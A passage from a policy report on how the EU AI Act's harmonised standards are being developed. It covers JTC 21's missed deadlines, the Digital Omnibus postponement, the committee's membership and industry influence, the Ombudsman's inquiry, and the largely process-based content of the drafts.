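The Commission's control is stronger, since it writes the request, reviews the draft and can refuse or restrict citation. It used this power to restrict the citation of EN 18031. But reviewing a draft against the law resolves few questions where the law is vague. With crushed stone, the open question is mostly technical, namely how much sulphur makes a floor crack. Hennessy and Mügge contrast this kind of problem with bias in AI systems, and ask how much bias is acceptable. If lawmakers have not answered that, the committee has to make a political choice, and a consultant has no legal criterion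 for judging it.

Lawmakers can keep more of these choices for public institutions. By the time of the Swedish report, ten product laws provided for common specifications as a fallback, and for electronic health records the Commission writes them by default. But the Commission would have to find the expertise to write more of them. The standards bodies themselves estimate that the employers of industry experts spend more than €900 million a year on voluntary standards work of all kinds, about fifty times what the EU contributes. *The Role of Standards in Future EU Digital Policy Legislation* (Micklitz, 2023), a study for two consumer organisations, proposes extensive reforms but assumes that digital law has no viable alternative to technical standards and that writing them requires the AI industry's expertise.

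## The timetable of the AI Act's standards, 2021 to 2026

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Under the proposal, the law's rules would apply two years after it entered into force. For companies to use harmonised standards from the start, the standards bodies and the Commission had to finish them in roughly that time. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for the work, JTC 21, in June 2021, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Parliament and the member states had barely begun to discuss the law then.

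### Two requests and two missed deadlines

In May 2023 the Commission sent its standardisation request, with a deadline of April 2025. It asked for standards on ten subjects:

- risk management
- the governance and quality of data
- record-keeping through logs
- transparency and information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management in the companies that provide AI systems
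- conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a system complies

These subjects follow the duties the Act imposes. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, which the Act treats as a high-risk use, must manage the software's risks, train it on suitable data and make sure people can oversee it.

Lawmakers were still negotiating the Act when the request went out. They published the final text in July 2024, so JTC 21 had it for only about nine months before its deadline. The European Commission had included a revision of the request in its 2024 standardisation work programme but adopted it only in June 2025, after the first deadline had passed.

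The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026, gives the new deadline as August 2025 and records that the committee missed it too. A public enquiry alone lasts 12 weeks, and the main drafts had not reached that stage by June, so the August deadline was already impossible to meet when the Commission set it. Slides about JTC 21 from the Council of the European Union give the deadline as August 2026. By then CEN and CENELEC had published only one of the requested standards.

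The committee also missed forecasts of its own. In April 2025 it expected drafts to enter public enquiry one after another over the summer, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) runs and a JTC 21 task group reviews. Only the quality management draft entered enquiry that year, in the autumn. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the Commission was by then pressing for the "long-overdue" texts.

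### Why the drafts were late

The best-documented cause is that international standards did not fit the law. CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022) presents the new committee as support for the AI committee that ISO and IEC already ran. Adopting that committee's texts would have spared JTC 21 much of the drafting. But according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard, was not fully aligned with the final Act. By September 2024 JTC 21 had also declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC, one of them on risk management (ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2024), and had seven months left to write them for Europe.

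Using international texts might not have been faster, though, because harmonised standards based on them take longer to draft on average than those written in Europe. JTC 21 kept one joint project, on logging, which it expects to cover at least part of the Act's record-keeping article.

Changes of scope also caused delay. JTC 21 finished its risk management draft in December 2025, but the draft's revised scope was still awaiting approval in February 2026. The committee also redrew the boundaries of its "trustworthiness framework". In February the framework had one part on logging, transparency and human oversight and another on accuracy and robustness. By July, logging, transparency and human oversight each had a separate part, according to a list from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's public portal for standards. These changes came very late, since the standards were due in 2025. It is not clear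 from the changes who disagreed with whom, or how many months each one took.

CEN and CENELEC do not pay their experts, and JTC 21's workload was heavy enough that in March 2025 the committee issued a health and safety paper with tips on managing stress, along with advice on running large meetings. There is less evidence that the committee had too few people. That spring, 195 members and observers were eligible to answer a JTC 21 survey, whereas about 110 people regularly took part in the work on DO-178C. JTC 21 probably lacked experienced people with time to draft, and a large committee can be slower than a small one if many of its members are new. The Council's slides support the idea that experience was short, because in them the Council asks national bodies to help newly appointed experts and to send high-quality comments that reflect a national consensus.

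The committee may also have been slow because engineers do not yet agree on how to check AI systems. Aviation and railway committees ran into this problem with machine learning. The evidence that it delayed JTC 21 is indirect. The first standard JTC 21 finished is mostly about how a company organises itself, while the drafts on data and bias, which need measures of qualities such as how representative a dataset is, were among the last to leave the working groups. But the pattern is not consistent, because the cybersecurity draft, which is also technical, reached enquiry in the same month as the risk management draft.

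The Commission contributed to the delay too. Its Joint Research Centre was still explaining what the Commission expected of the standards in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, published after the Act became law in August 2024 and at most eight months before the first deadline. The Commission also reviews JTC 21's drafts before they go to public enquiry. About five months passed between the completion of the risk management draft and its enquiry, and some of that time was spent on the change of scope. An early review can save time later if it catches faults that would otherwise delay citation.

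### The October 2025 measures

The governing Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC met from 14 to 16 October 2025 and adopted what they called an exceptional package, meant to deliver the standards by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two departures from normal practice.

The Boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the work to finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups, which would normally have done this, would instead receive each draft "for information and final comments" before it went to public enquiry.

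The Boards also shortened the process after the enquiry. A draft that passed the enquiry vote would go straight to publication, even if members had asked for technical changes. JTC 21 would deal with their comments in the next version, which it would start immediately. For example, national bodies might approve the draft on human oversight, but several might point out that a clause on when a person must be able to stop the system is ambiguous. Normally the committee would rewrite the clause and hold a second vote. Under the package, the published standard would contain the ambiguous clause, and companies would have to work with it until the second edition.

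JTC 21 presented a new calendar at its next plenary, in Copenhagen. ETUC reported in December 2025 that the calendar depended on strict time limits for resolving comments.

JTC 21's working papers are confidential, so it is hard to document what members said against the package. CEN and CENELEC devote much of their statement to defending its inclusiveness, which suggests that the main complaint was a lack of it. That complaint would be reasonable, because experts outside the small group see the six drafts only when they are nearly finished and have little time to change them. Comments at the enquiry also have less influence if the committee can publish before answering them. CEN and CENELEC reply that the enquiry remains open to everyone and that the measures are temporary. They also say they consulted the groups that represent consumers, workers and small firms in European standardisation,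 but not whether those groups agreed.

In November 2026, after an inquiry prompted by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the standards work more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### EN 18286, the first result

National members could still stop a draft by voting against it at the enquiry, and they did so with the quality management standard, whose enquiry closed at the end of January 2026. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), too few members voted for the draft, and they represented too small a share of the population. If CEN's usual thresholds applied, fewer than 55% of the members voting were in favour, so the opposition went well beyond a few large countries. The members'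 reasons are not public, and there is no evidence that they were protesting against the October package.

The enquiry also produced 1,288 comments. The project's editor proposed an answer to each, and experts could ask the group to reconsider answers they disagreed with. JTC 21 set aside five days in London in early March for those requests. If the group had discussed every comment over five eight-hour days, it would have had less than two minutes for each.

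The draft of EN 18286 had failed, so it could not skip the formal vote, which closed in June (CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). The package's main shortcut, skipping that vote, therefore did not speed up the only requested standard finished so far. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

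That last step took only three months. By the Council's 2024 averages, it takes about 14 months to submit a finished harmonised standard and get it cited. The Commission had been assessing JTC 21's provisional drafts since early 2025, which probably helped, and it was under pressure to produce a result.

The citation covers only Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have a quality management system. The maker of the recruitment software can now follow EN 18286 and have the presumption of conformity for its procedures, but it still has no cited standard for the software's accuracy, training data or human oversight. It could also buy the wrong standard, because CEN and CENELEC have been working to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard too, but do not intend to harmonise it under the Act.

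### The Digital Omnibus on AI

By the time EN 18286 was ready, lawmakers had decided to postpone the rules it supports. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk rules were due to apply.

| High-risk systems | Old date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
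| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

In the preamble, lawmakers say compliance became more burdensome than they had expected because the standards were late, common specifications and other guidance were lacking, and member states were slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the Act. Danish Standards, which runs JTC 21's secretariat, similarly explains the postponement in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* as a way to give companies access to standards and guidelines before the rules apply. Because so much else was unfinished, the EU might have postponed the rules even if JTC 21 had been on time.

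The delay has a longer-lasting effect because systems already on sale are exempt. A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply can keep selling the same model afterwards without new obligations, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The recruitment software could therefore go on sale in November 2027 and stay on sale unchanged without meeting the high-risk rules. Under the old dates, it would have had to be on the market by August 2026 to be exempt. It is not known how many companies will use the exemption, and it may be of little use for software that needs regular redesign.

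The new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. Lawmakers say only that the Commission should have the supporting measures in place "in due time".

They have also given the standards bodies more work. The Commission is to request further standards for products that fall under both the AI Act and another product law, and these should build on the AI Act standards already cited. Committees can't do much of that work until JTC 21 finishes. For machinery, the regulation moves most AI requirements into the machinery law, but manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's standards until machinery has its own.

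### The remaining drafts

| Subject | Document | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry from May 2026; German comment period ended 11 November |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Enquiry from May 2026; publication planned for January 2027 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | 2026 draft issued for comment |
| Logging (joint project with ISO and IEC) | prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Enquiry ended in February 2026 |
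| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Separate draft by July 2026, in development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Separate draft by July 2026, in development |
| Accuracy and robustness | Numbered prEN 18229-2 until the split | About to go to the Commission in February 2026 |
| Data governance and quality | prEN 18284 | Due to go to the Commission by 15 June 2026 |
| Bias, a companion to the data standard | prEN 18283 | Due to go to the Commission by 15 June 2026 |
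| Conformity assessment | – | In development in October 2026 |

The Parliament's researchers listed everything except EN 18286 as still under development on 21 October 2026. Some of the recorded stages date from earlier, so a few drafts may have advanced since then. JTC 21 is also preparing standards on how to test systems that process language or images, and a report on how all the documents relate to each other.

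The cybersecurity draft was due on 27 August 2025 and reached enquiry more than eight months later, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026). The dates for the risk management draft are harder to interpret. The enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is from May, and the Finnish standards body SFS (2026) took comments on it until 9 July. Germany's comment period began only on 11 September, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The two periods span 26 weeks, but an enquiry can last at most 16. Germany may have waited for a translation, or the draft may have gone out for comment a second time.

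The Commission cited EN 18286 about eight and a half months after its enquiry ended, which gives a rough idea of how long the other standards will take. At that pace, if the German deadline marked the end of the risk management enquiry, the Commission would cite that standard in late July 2027. Companies would then have about four months to apply it before the December deadline. The enquiry itself takes 12 weeks, so at the same pace the Commission would cite any draft that enters enquiry after the end of December 2026 only after the deadline.

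A draft that passes its enquiry vote could move faster than EN 18286, which spent over five months on comments and the formal vote. The October package would remove most of that time. But the drafts still to come cover subjects that may be harder to agree on, and members have already rejected one text.

### Comparison with aviation and railways

| Standard | Start | Planned end | Publication | Legal recognition | Months elapsed |
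|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | December 2004 | 2008 | December 2011 | July 2013 (FAA) | 84 to publication, 103 to recognition |
| EN 50716 | Not found | Not found | November 2023 | Not found | – |
| ED-324 | June 2019 | End of 2025, later end of 2026 | None yet | None yet | 90 so far |
| EN 18286 | May 2023 | April 2025 | July 2026 | October 2026 | 38 to publication, 41 to citation |
| All the requested AI Act standards | May 2023 | April 2025 | Incomplete | Incomplete | 43 so far |

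These figures, which make JTC 21 look more than twice as fast as the committee behind DO-178C, overstate its relative speed. DO-178C came out as a complete set, with its supplements and supporting documents, whereas EN 18286 is a single standard. It also covers the subject where JTC 21 could borrow most from existing practice, since companies have run quality management systems for decades. A fairer figure for the AI Act would be the time until the last of the requested standards is cited, which nobody knows yet.

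The starting points also differ. The DO-178C count begins when RTCA and EUROCAE approved the committee. JTC 21 had existed for almost two years when the Commission's request arrived. Counting from June 2021 gives 64 months to the first citation, and counting from May 2024, when the AI Office indicated that the existing international standard did not fit, gives 29. The count from May 2024 is the closest match to the test of speed used for aviation, where manufacturers waited almost nine years for DO-178C.

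The delay to the AI Act's standards was shorter than the delay to DO-178C, but it could cause more trouble. While aviation's committee worked on DO-178C, manufacturers could keep using DO-178B and negotiate the gaps with their regulator. AI providers had no earlier harmonised standard to use, and most would not have had a regulator to negotiate with, because they assess their own systems. The EU dealt with the delay by moving the law's dates.

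Only the end of the process is on record for EN 50716. ED-324 is the closest comparison in subject matter, since its committee, like JTC 21, is writing rules for machine learning from scratch. That committee has worked for seven and a half years on a narrower task, which covers only frozen models in one industry at the lower assurance levels. JTC 21 has to cover uses from recruitment to medical devices, and harm to people's rights as well as their safety.

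Given this record, the Commission's first deadline was unrealistic. It allowed 23 months, when standards take 37 months to draft on average, and the work covered a subject with little settled practice and a law that was not yet final. EN 18286 took 38 months from request to adoption, close to the average.

JTC 21 deserves more of the blame for the delays after the spring of 2025. By then it knew the final law and the state of its own drafts, yet it expected most of them to reach enquiry about a year earlier than they did. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC set themselves a target of late 2026, which has also slipped for nearly every subject. The Commission's reviews account for some of the delay, though the public dates are not enough to work out exactly how much.

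Lawmakers could have foreseen much of the problem. By the Council's averages, a harmonised standard takes about 4.4 years from the Commission's request to its citation, so standards requested in May 2023 would be cited in the autumn of 2027. That is more than a year after the original date for the high-risk rules. The new date of December 2027 leaves companies a few weeks to spare, provided that JTC 21's most difficult drafts take no longer than an average standard.

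## Who writes the AI Act's standards

RTCA printed the names of more than 250 people who worked on DO-178B. JTC 21 publishes no list of its members, although its standards will affect people's rights as well as their safety. For example, a clause on training data could determine how thoroughly the maker of recruitment software must check for bias against women.

### Joining the committee

According to the European Commission, experts join by applying through their national standards body. Each body runs a "mirror committee" that follows JTC 21's work and settles the country's position. The size of JTC 21 is uncertain. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) puts it at more than 300 experts, with more than 1,000 in the mirror committees, while the Commission's figure for JTC 21 in January 2025 was "more than 200".

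An employer can make joining easy. In *Standards development for the EU AI Act* (2025), White and Larsson told colleagues at Lund University that any employee could take part, because the university's AI network supports membership of the Swedish mirror committee. People without such an employer have to pay the fee and travel costs and find the time themselves. In Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), a participant from a non-profit recalls that getting access to the documents took nine months.

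A company with offices in several countries can join the national body in each of them, according to Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC. Experts speak for themselves in the working groups that write the drafts, so such a company can have several of its experts speaking there. An officer in one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. If that is typical, a firm that can pay someone to draft gains more influence than its number of seats suggests.

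EU law also provides for small firms, consumers, environmental groups and workers to take part in standards work, each group through one EU-funded organisation. The European Commission described their role in JTC 21 in a reply to the European Ombudsman. The grant figures are yearly averages and cover standards work on all subjects.

| Organisation | Represents | EU grant per year | Part in JTC 21 |
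|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Follows the work but seems to stay out of technical discussions |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

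These organisations can lead groups but cannot vote. SBS holds a strong position because the leader of a working group helps judge when the group has reached consensus. But small firms are part of industry and may also prefer requirements that are cheap to follow.

JTC 21 borrows some texts from ISO and IEC, which do not automatically admit the four organisations. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) warns that this borrowing may further reduce the influence of weaker European groups.

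### Two counts of the members

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21 in their profiles or whose involvement was clear from other people's posts. It added a few names from other online sources, for a total of 143 people.

| Employer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
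| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together accounted for 55%. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies, most of which had only one person on the committee. Microsoft and IBM had four current employees each, and Amazon had two. Huawei employed all four people from Chinese companies.

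About 13 people, nearly a quarter of the corporate representatives, came from American companies. They made up 9% of the sample, the same share as civil society, so large US firms do not dominate by headcount. However, some of the consultants may work for them. Consultants do not have to declare their clients publicly, and Corporate Europe Observatory's sources suggested that large companies pay them to sit on national bodies in countries where the companies have no office.

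The national committees matter at least as much, because their countries hold the votes. Industry had more than half the seats on the three committees that Corporate Europe Observatory could examine. Civil society accounted for 4% of France's committee and two of the 89 people on Britain's. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry.

The study relies on what people say about themselves online, and it probably missed more than a quarter of the committee. Consultants have a commercial reason to advertise their membership, so the sample may contain too many of them, although Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to expect a bias.

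A JTC 21 task group sent members a questionnaire in March 2025. The European Commission reports that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Two months before the questionnaire, the Commission had acknowledged in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry was still the majority. The questionnaire results are on an internal platform, so outsiders cannot check how many people answered or who counted as independent.

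The two counts may differ mainly in how they classify consultants. If all 24 consultants in the campaigners' sample counted as independents, industry's share would fall from 55% to 38%.

Neither count measures influence. One expert with long experience told Corporate Europe Observatory about hearing people from seven countries give very similar opinions, then realising they all had the same line manager. One company's view could look like a consensus in such a meeting. But a single specialist in discrimination law might also change a draft, and civil society participants said they were making a positive difference.

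The same caution applies to leadership posts. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, but the rules require delegation heads to present the position their national body agreed on. The count also doesn't reliably show who wrote the six drafts that the standards bodies moved to a small group in October 2025.

### What AI companies say about cost and access

Kilian and colleagues interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI, including start-ups, small and medium-sized firms, larger corporations and public bodies. The interviewees included Mistral, a French developer of language models, and Helsing, a defence company. From the interviews, Kilian and colleagues identified high annual compliance costs, unequal participation in the committees and too little time as main problems. Under the law's old dates, companies would have had about six months to apply the finished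 standards, but they needed at least twelve.

Small firms stay away from the committees mainly because they need their people and money for their core business, according to Kilian and colleagues. Trade associations represent many of them instead. Larger firms that attend can argue for their own interests. They also learn early what the standards will require, even if they don't change the text.

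The price of the documents is probably a small part of the cost. At €100 to €300 each, the roughly 35 standards in JTC 21's programme would cost €3,500 to €10,500, and a provider would not need all of them. Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, says that figures as high as 40 overstate how many standards support the Act, and people can now read cited standards without buying them. Staff time probably costs much more. *Making digital regulation work*, a summary of the study, estimates that applying a single standard takes 6 to 12 months.

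The researchers have interests of their own. Kilian is chief executive of CertifAI, which tests AI systems, and a board member of the German AI Association. Ebel also works at CertifAI, and Jäck works for the policy institute of General Catalyst, a venture capital firm. Investors and AI developers would benefit from later deadlines and cheaper standards, while a testing company benefits when firms need help to comply. The study also focused on "leading" organisations, so it is better evidence of what concerns established AI companies than of what concerns a five-person start-up.

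Kilian and colleagues also write that large US technology and consulting companies often make up the majority of participants. The LinkedIn sample does not support this for the committee as a whole, because American companies and all the consultancies together make up only about 26% of the sample. It may be true of particular meetings, since one expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that they had been the only European in the room.

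### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of one working group. It complained to the European Ombudsman on 16 July, before the Commission had answered. The Commission replied in August that it held no documents showing who the experts worked for. The committee's online platform shows officials which national body appointed an expert, but not the expert's employer.

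The campaigners wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups. Under such rules, the Commission would publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September, according to her office's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026).

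One of her questions concerned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. In the James Elliott judgment, the Court of Justice had relied on the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of their work. In its February 2026 reply, the Commission accepted that it has a duty to monitor the process. Seven officials were following JTC 21 as observers, and CEN and CENELEC had to report every six months, including on how they ensured fair representation.

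The Commission resisted the main demands for openness. It argued that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, because a standard has no legal effect until it is cited, and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. It also argued that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups would exclude companies that provide AI systems, whose expertise the committee needs.

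That is a good reason to let people with conflicts of interest take part, but not to keep their employers secret. RTCA published its members' names and affiliations and still attracted most of the large manufacturers. The Commission was more cautious, replying that someone would have to assess how disclosure would affect the standards bodies' business model.

In their own answer, CEN and CENELEC cited their rule against sharing working documents outside the bodies involved, and noted that anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry. They also said they had done more than usual to inform the public, through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

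In the European Ombudsman's letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho wrote that the reply had clarified how the Commission monitors the work, but that the lack of public access to agendas, minutes and membership remained an important issue. The Court had ordered the release of finished standards without deciding whether the public interest also covers documents from the drafting. Anjinho asked to meet Commission staff to find out what legal means the Commission had to require more openness.

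In her decision of 25 November 2026, announced two days later, European Ombudsman Anjinho found no maladministration by the Commission. She concluded that it had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to increase civil society's participation. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies more transparent. She also made several suggestions, but they are not binding, so JTC 21's membership may well remain secret. The decision was about the Commission's conduct and does not settle whether companies have had too much influence on the drafts.

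### Disputes over the text

There is no public record of JTC 21 weakening a requirement because companies opposed it. Large technology companies lost both of the disputes whose details are known.

The first dispute was about ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard. According to an expert who worked on both the international and the European committee, US technology companies pushed hard to make it the AI Act's quality management standard. The editor of JTC 21's version was a Microsoft employee who had also edited the international one. Even so, JTC 21 decided to go through the text line by line and depart from it where the Act required. Corporate Europe Observatory estimates that the dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. That work eventually produced EN 18286.

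The other dispute was about the meaning of "risk". In ISO/IEC 42001, risk means risk to the organisation, whereas the Act covers risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose recruitment software wrongly rejects older applicants. Its maker could, under the international definition, weigh the cost of fixing the fault against the chance of a lawsuit or lost sales, but the Act requires it to consider the harm to the applicants. The same expert said that nobody on the international committee had challenged the definition until it came up in JTC 21.

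These defeats may owe more to the Commission than to the balance of interests on the committee. The Commission told JTC 21 that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable, and it makes the final decision on citation. Hennessy and Mügge write that the EU admits it intervened in exceptional ways by joining working-group discussions, especially on fundamental rights. They warn that such interference could damage the legitimacy of European standardisation.

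Companies may have had more influence earlier, on the ISO and IEC texts. The expert who described the two disputes also said that industry lobbying often limited these texts to recommendations, because requirements are expensive. In late 2024, more than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing were highly similar to ISO and IEC texts. Seven of the international texts had a named editor, and six of those editors represented companies. If a strict requirement never got into the international text, comparing European drafts would not show that it was missing.

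Some industry groups lobby openly. The German digital association Bitkom asked the Commission to rely on existing industry practice wherever possible and to delay the high-risk rules by 24 months (*Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*). Lawmakers later granted a shorter delay, but the missing standards were a strong reason to do so regardless of Bitkom's request, and JTC 21 did not make the decision.

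JTC 21's confidentiality rules, which ETUC reminds its newsletter readers about, prevent a proper test of industry's influence. The code of conduct also limits when experts can identify one another. This restriction applies only to information that is not in the official minutes, and it allows disclosure with consent, although Corporate Europe Observatory quotes only part of the sentence and presents it as a general ban. The exceptions are of little help to outsiders, who cannot see the minutes either. Most of the people Hennessy and Mügge spoke to would talk freely only off the record.

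The lack of a documented case therefore proves little. Researchers could compare the enquiry draft of EN 18286 with the published text and look for dropped requirements, but apparently nobody has published such a comparison.

### Expertise, votes and review

The Commission defends industry's large role as a "functional feature" of technical standards. People who have built a recruitment model know which tests for bias are practical and which ones a company could pass without improving anything. Smith, who takes part in the work, calls JTC 21 the largest and most inclusive committee structure anyone in the field has seen.

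JTC 21 includes a broader range of groups than aviation's governing bodies. EUROCAE's council has no passenger group or trade union, whereas JTC 21 includes the children's rights group 5Rights, the equality bodies' network Equinet and the non-profit Algorithm Audit. The European Commission says that more civil society experts take part than in standards work for any other product safety law. JTC 21 also needs them more, because its standards have to protect rights that engineers do not normally deal with.

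National votes are another safeguard, and members rejected the first version of EN 18286. But the votes are not fully independent of industry, because industry representatives make up most of the mirror committees that decide how to vote, at least in the three countries that Corporate Europe Observatory examined.

The Commission's review is more independent. For earlier laws it relied on consultants managed by Ernst & Young, which also has people on JTC 21. For the AI Act it decided to assess the standards itself, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* explains. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their scope, level of detail and how they fitted together. Their checklist requires clear wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and tests that others can reproduce. Reviewers can use it to catch vague clauses, but not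 to decide how much bias is acceptable.

EU grants have helped groups that could not otherwise afford to take part, and separate funding pays for some individual experts. But the four organisations together receive about €4.2 million a year for standards work on all subjects. That is less than half a percent of what the employers of industry experts spend, which the standards bodies estimate at €900 million.

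The older objection that private bodies should not make public rules appears again in the Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* (2025). Giving consumers and workers more seats would not fully answer that objection.

### Aviation's checks and the AI Act

Companies wrote much of aviation's software standard too, but an authority has to approve an aircraft before it carries passengers. Under the AI Act, most providers of AI systems for the listed uses, such as recruitment, may assess their own products. National authorities can investigate later, but by then the software may already have rejected thousands of applicants.

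Outside assessment is compulsory for some AI, including software in medical devices that already need a notified body. For some other systems, whether it is compulsory depends on the standards. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a company that sells software for reading emotions from faces. The company needs a notified body unless it fully applies harmonised standards that cover the Act's requirements. A weak standard would therefore set a low bar and also remove the outside assessor who might have noticed the weakness.

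The FAA's approval process failed on the 737 MAX, but the agency had the power to demand a safer design. No official has that power over a self-assessed AI system before it goes on sale.

Aviation regulators can also correct their rules after public accident investigations. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, but it does not create an equivalent of an air accident investigation body. Many AI failures would also be harder to notice than an aircraft crash. A rejected job applicant rarely learns whether software was to blame. Discrimination may become visible only when someone compares thousands of decisions, and the employer or the software company holds that data.

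Aircraft makers have a common interest in safety, because a crash can frighten passengers away from flying in general. That shared incentive is probably weaker for AI. Employers buy recruitment software, but bias in it harms job applicants, so a biased product may sell as well as a fair one.

Companies on JTC 21 have conflicting interests. Multinationals prefer standards close to the international ones, which are less useful to a small firm that sells only in Europe. Testing companies such as DEKRA, which had two people in the LinkedIn sample, earn more when the rules require more testing. These differences make it harder for one group of companies to control the text, but no company loses a sale when the software unfairly rejects an applicant.

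## Whether the AI Act's standards are technically adequate

The texts that JTC 21 has published or opened to enquiry mostly describe how a company should work towards software that is safe enough and respects people's rights. They leave the company to decide when its software meets those goals.

### What the texts require

The table shows whether each text sets a process, a test method or a threshold the product must meet. JTC 21 had apparently not opened the last four drafts to enquiry by autumn 2026, so those rows show what the Joint Research Centre expected of them in 2024.

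| Subject | What the text sets | Who chooses the pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | Process | Provider |
| Risk management | Process, including testing | Provider |
| Logging | Required capability, with extra duties for some kinds of harm | Partly the standard |
| Cybersecurity | Process, kinds of test, criteria for judging measures | Not public |
| Data quality | Process, metrics and methods of measurement | Not public |
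| Bias | Process and methods of reducing bias | Not public |
| Transparency | Expected: information to supply | – |
| Human oversight | Expected: process for choosing and testing measures | Provider |
| Accuracy | Expected: criteria for choosing metrics and thresholds | Provider |
| Robustness | Expected: criteria for choosing metrics and test conditions | Provider |

None of the public material includes a numerical pass mark for how well an AI system must perform.

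The quality management standard EN 18286 requires less than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) suggests when it says the standard "changes everything". The fullest public version is the enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), which JTC 21 revised after members rejected it. Under that draft, the provider must translate the law into complete, unambiguous and testable requirements for its own system, then write test plans with "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results. An auditor can check that the provider set a limit and met it, but can object that the limit is too low only on general grounds, such as that tests must suit the system's purpose and follow best practice.

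CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on risk management requires providers to set "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The provider identifies hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, reduces the risk, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This follows ISO 14971, the medical-device standard, which also lets the manufacturer set the levels. A notified body reviews the manufacturer's choice for most medical devices, but most providers of AI for the Act's listed uses will review their own.

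The logging draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), is more specific. The system must record events automatically, and the records must let an authority reconstruct whether the system stayed within its intended purpose. The duties depend on the kind of harm. If a harm would be irreversible, the provider must keep the logs long enough for someone to identify and attribute it. For example, a hospital might discover only after two years that software had missed a tumour, so deleting the logs after six months would be too soon. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the technical detail comes from the international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, and that the European text fits it to the Act.

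For cybersecurity, CEN-CENELEC lists attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading examples in the training data. The provider needs measures to prevent and detect each kind of attack and to limit the damage. According to its scope, the draft contains "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is good enough. But if a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use another measure and justify it in its documentation.

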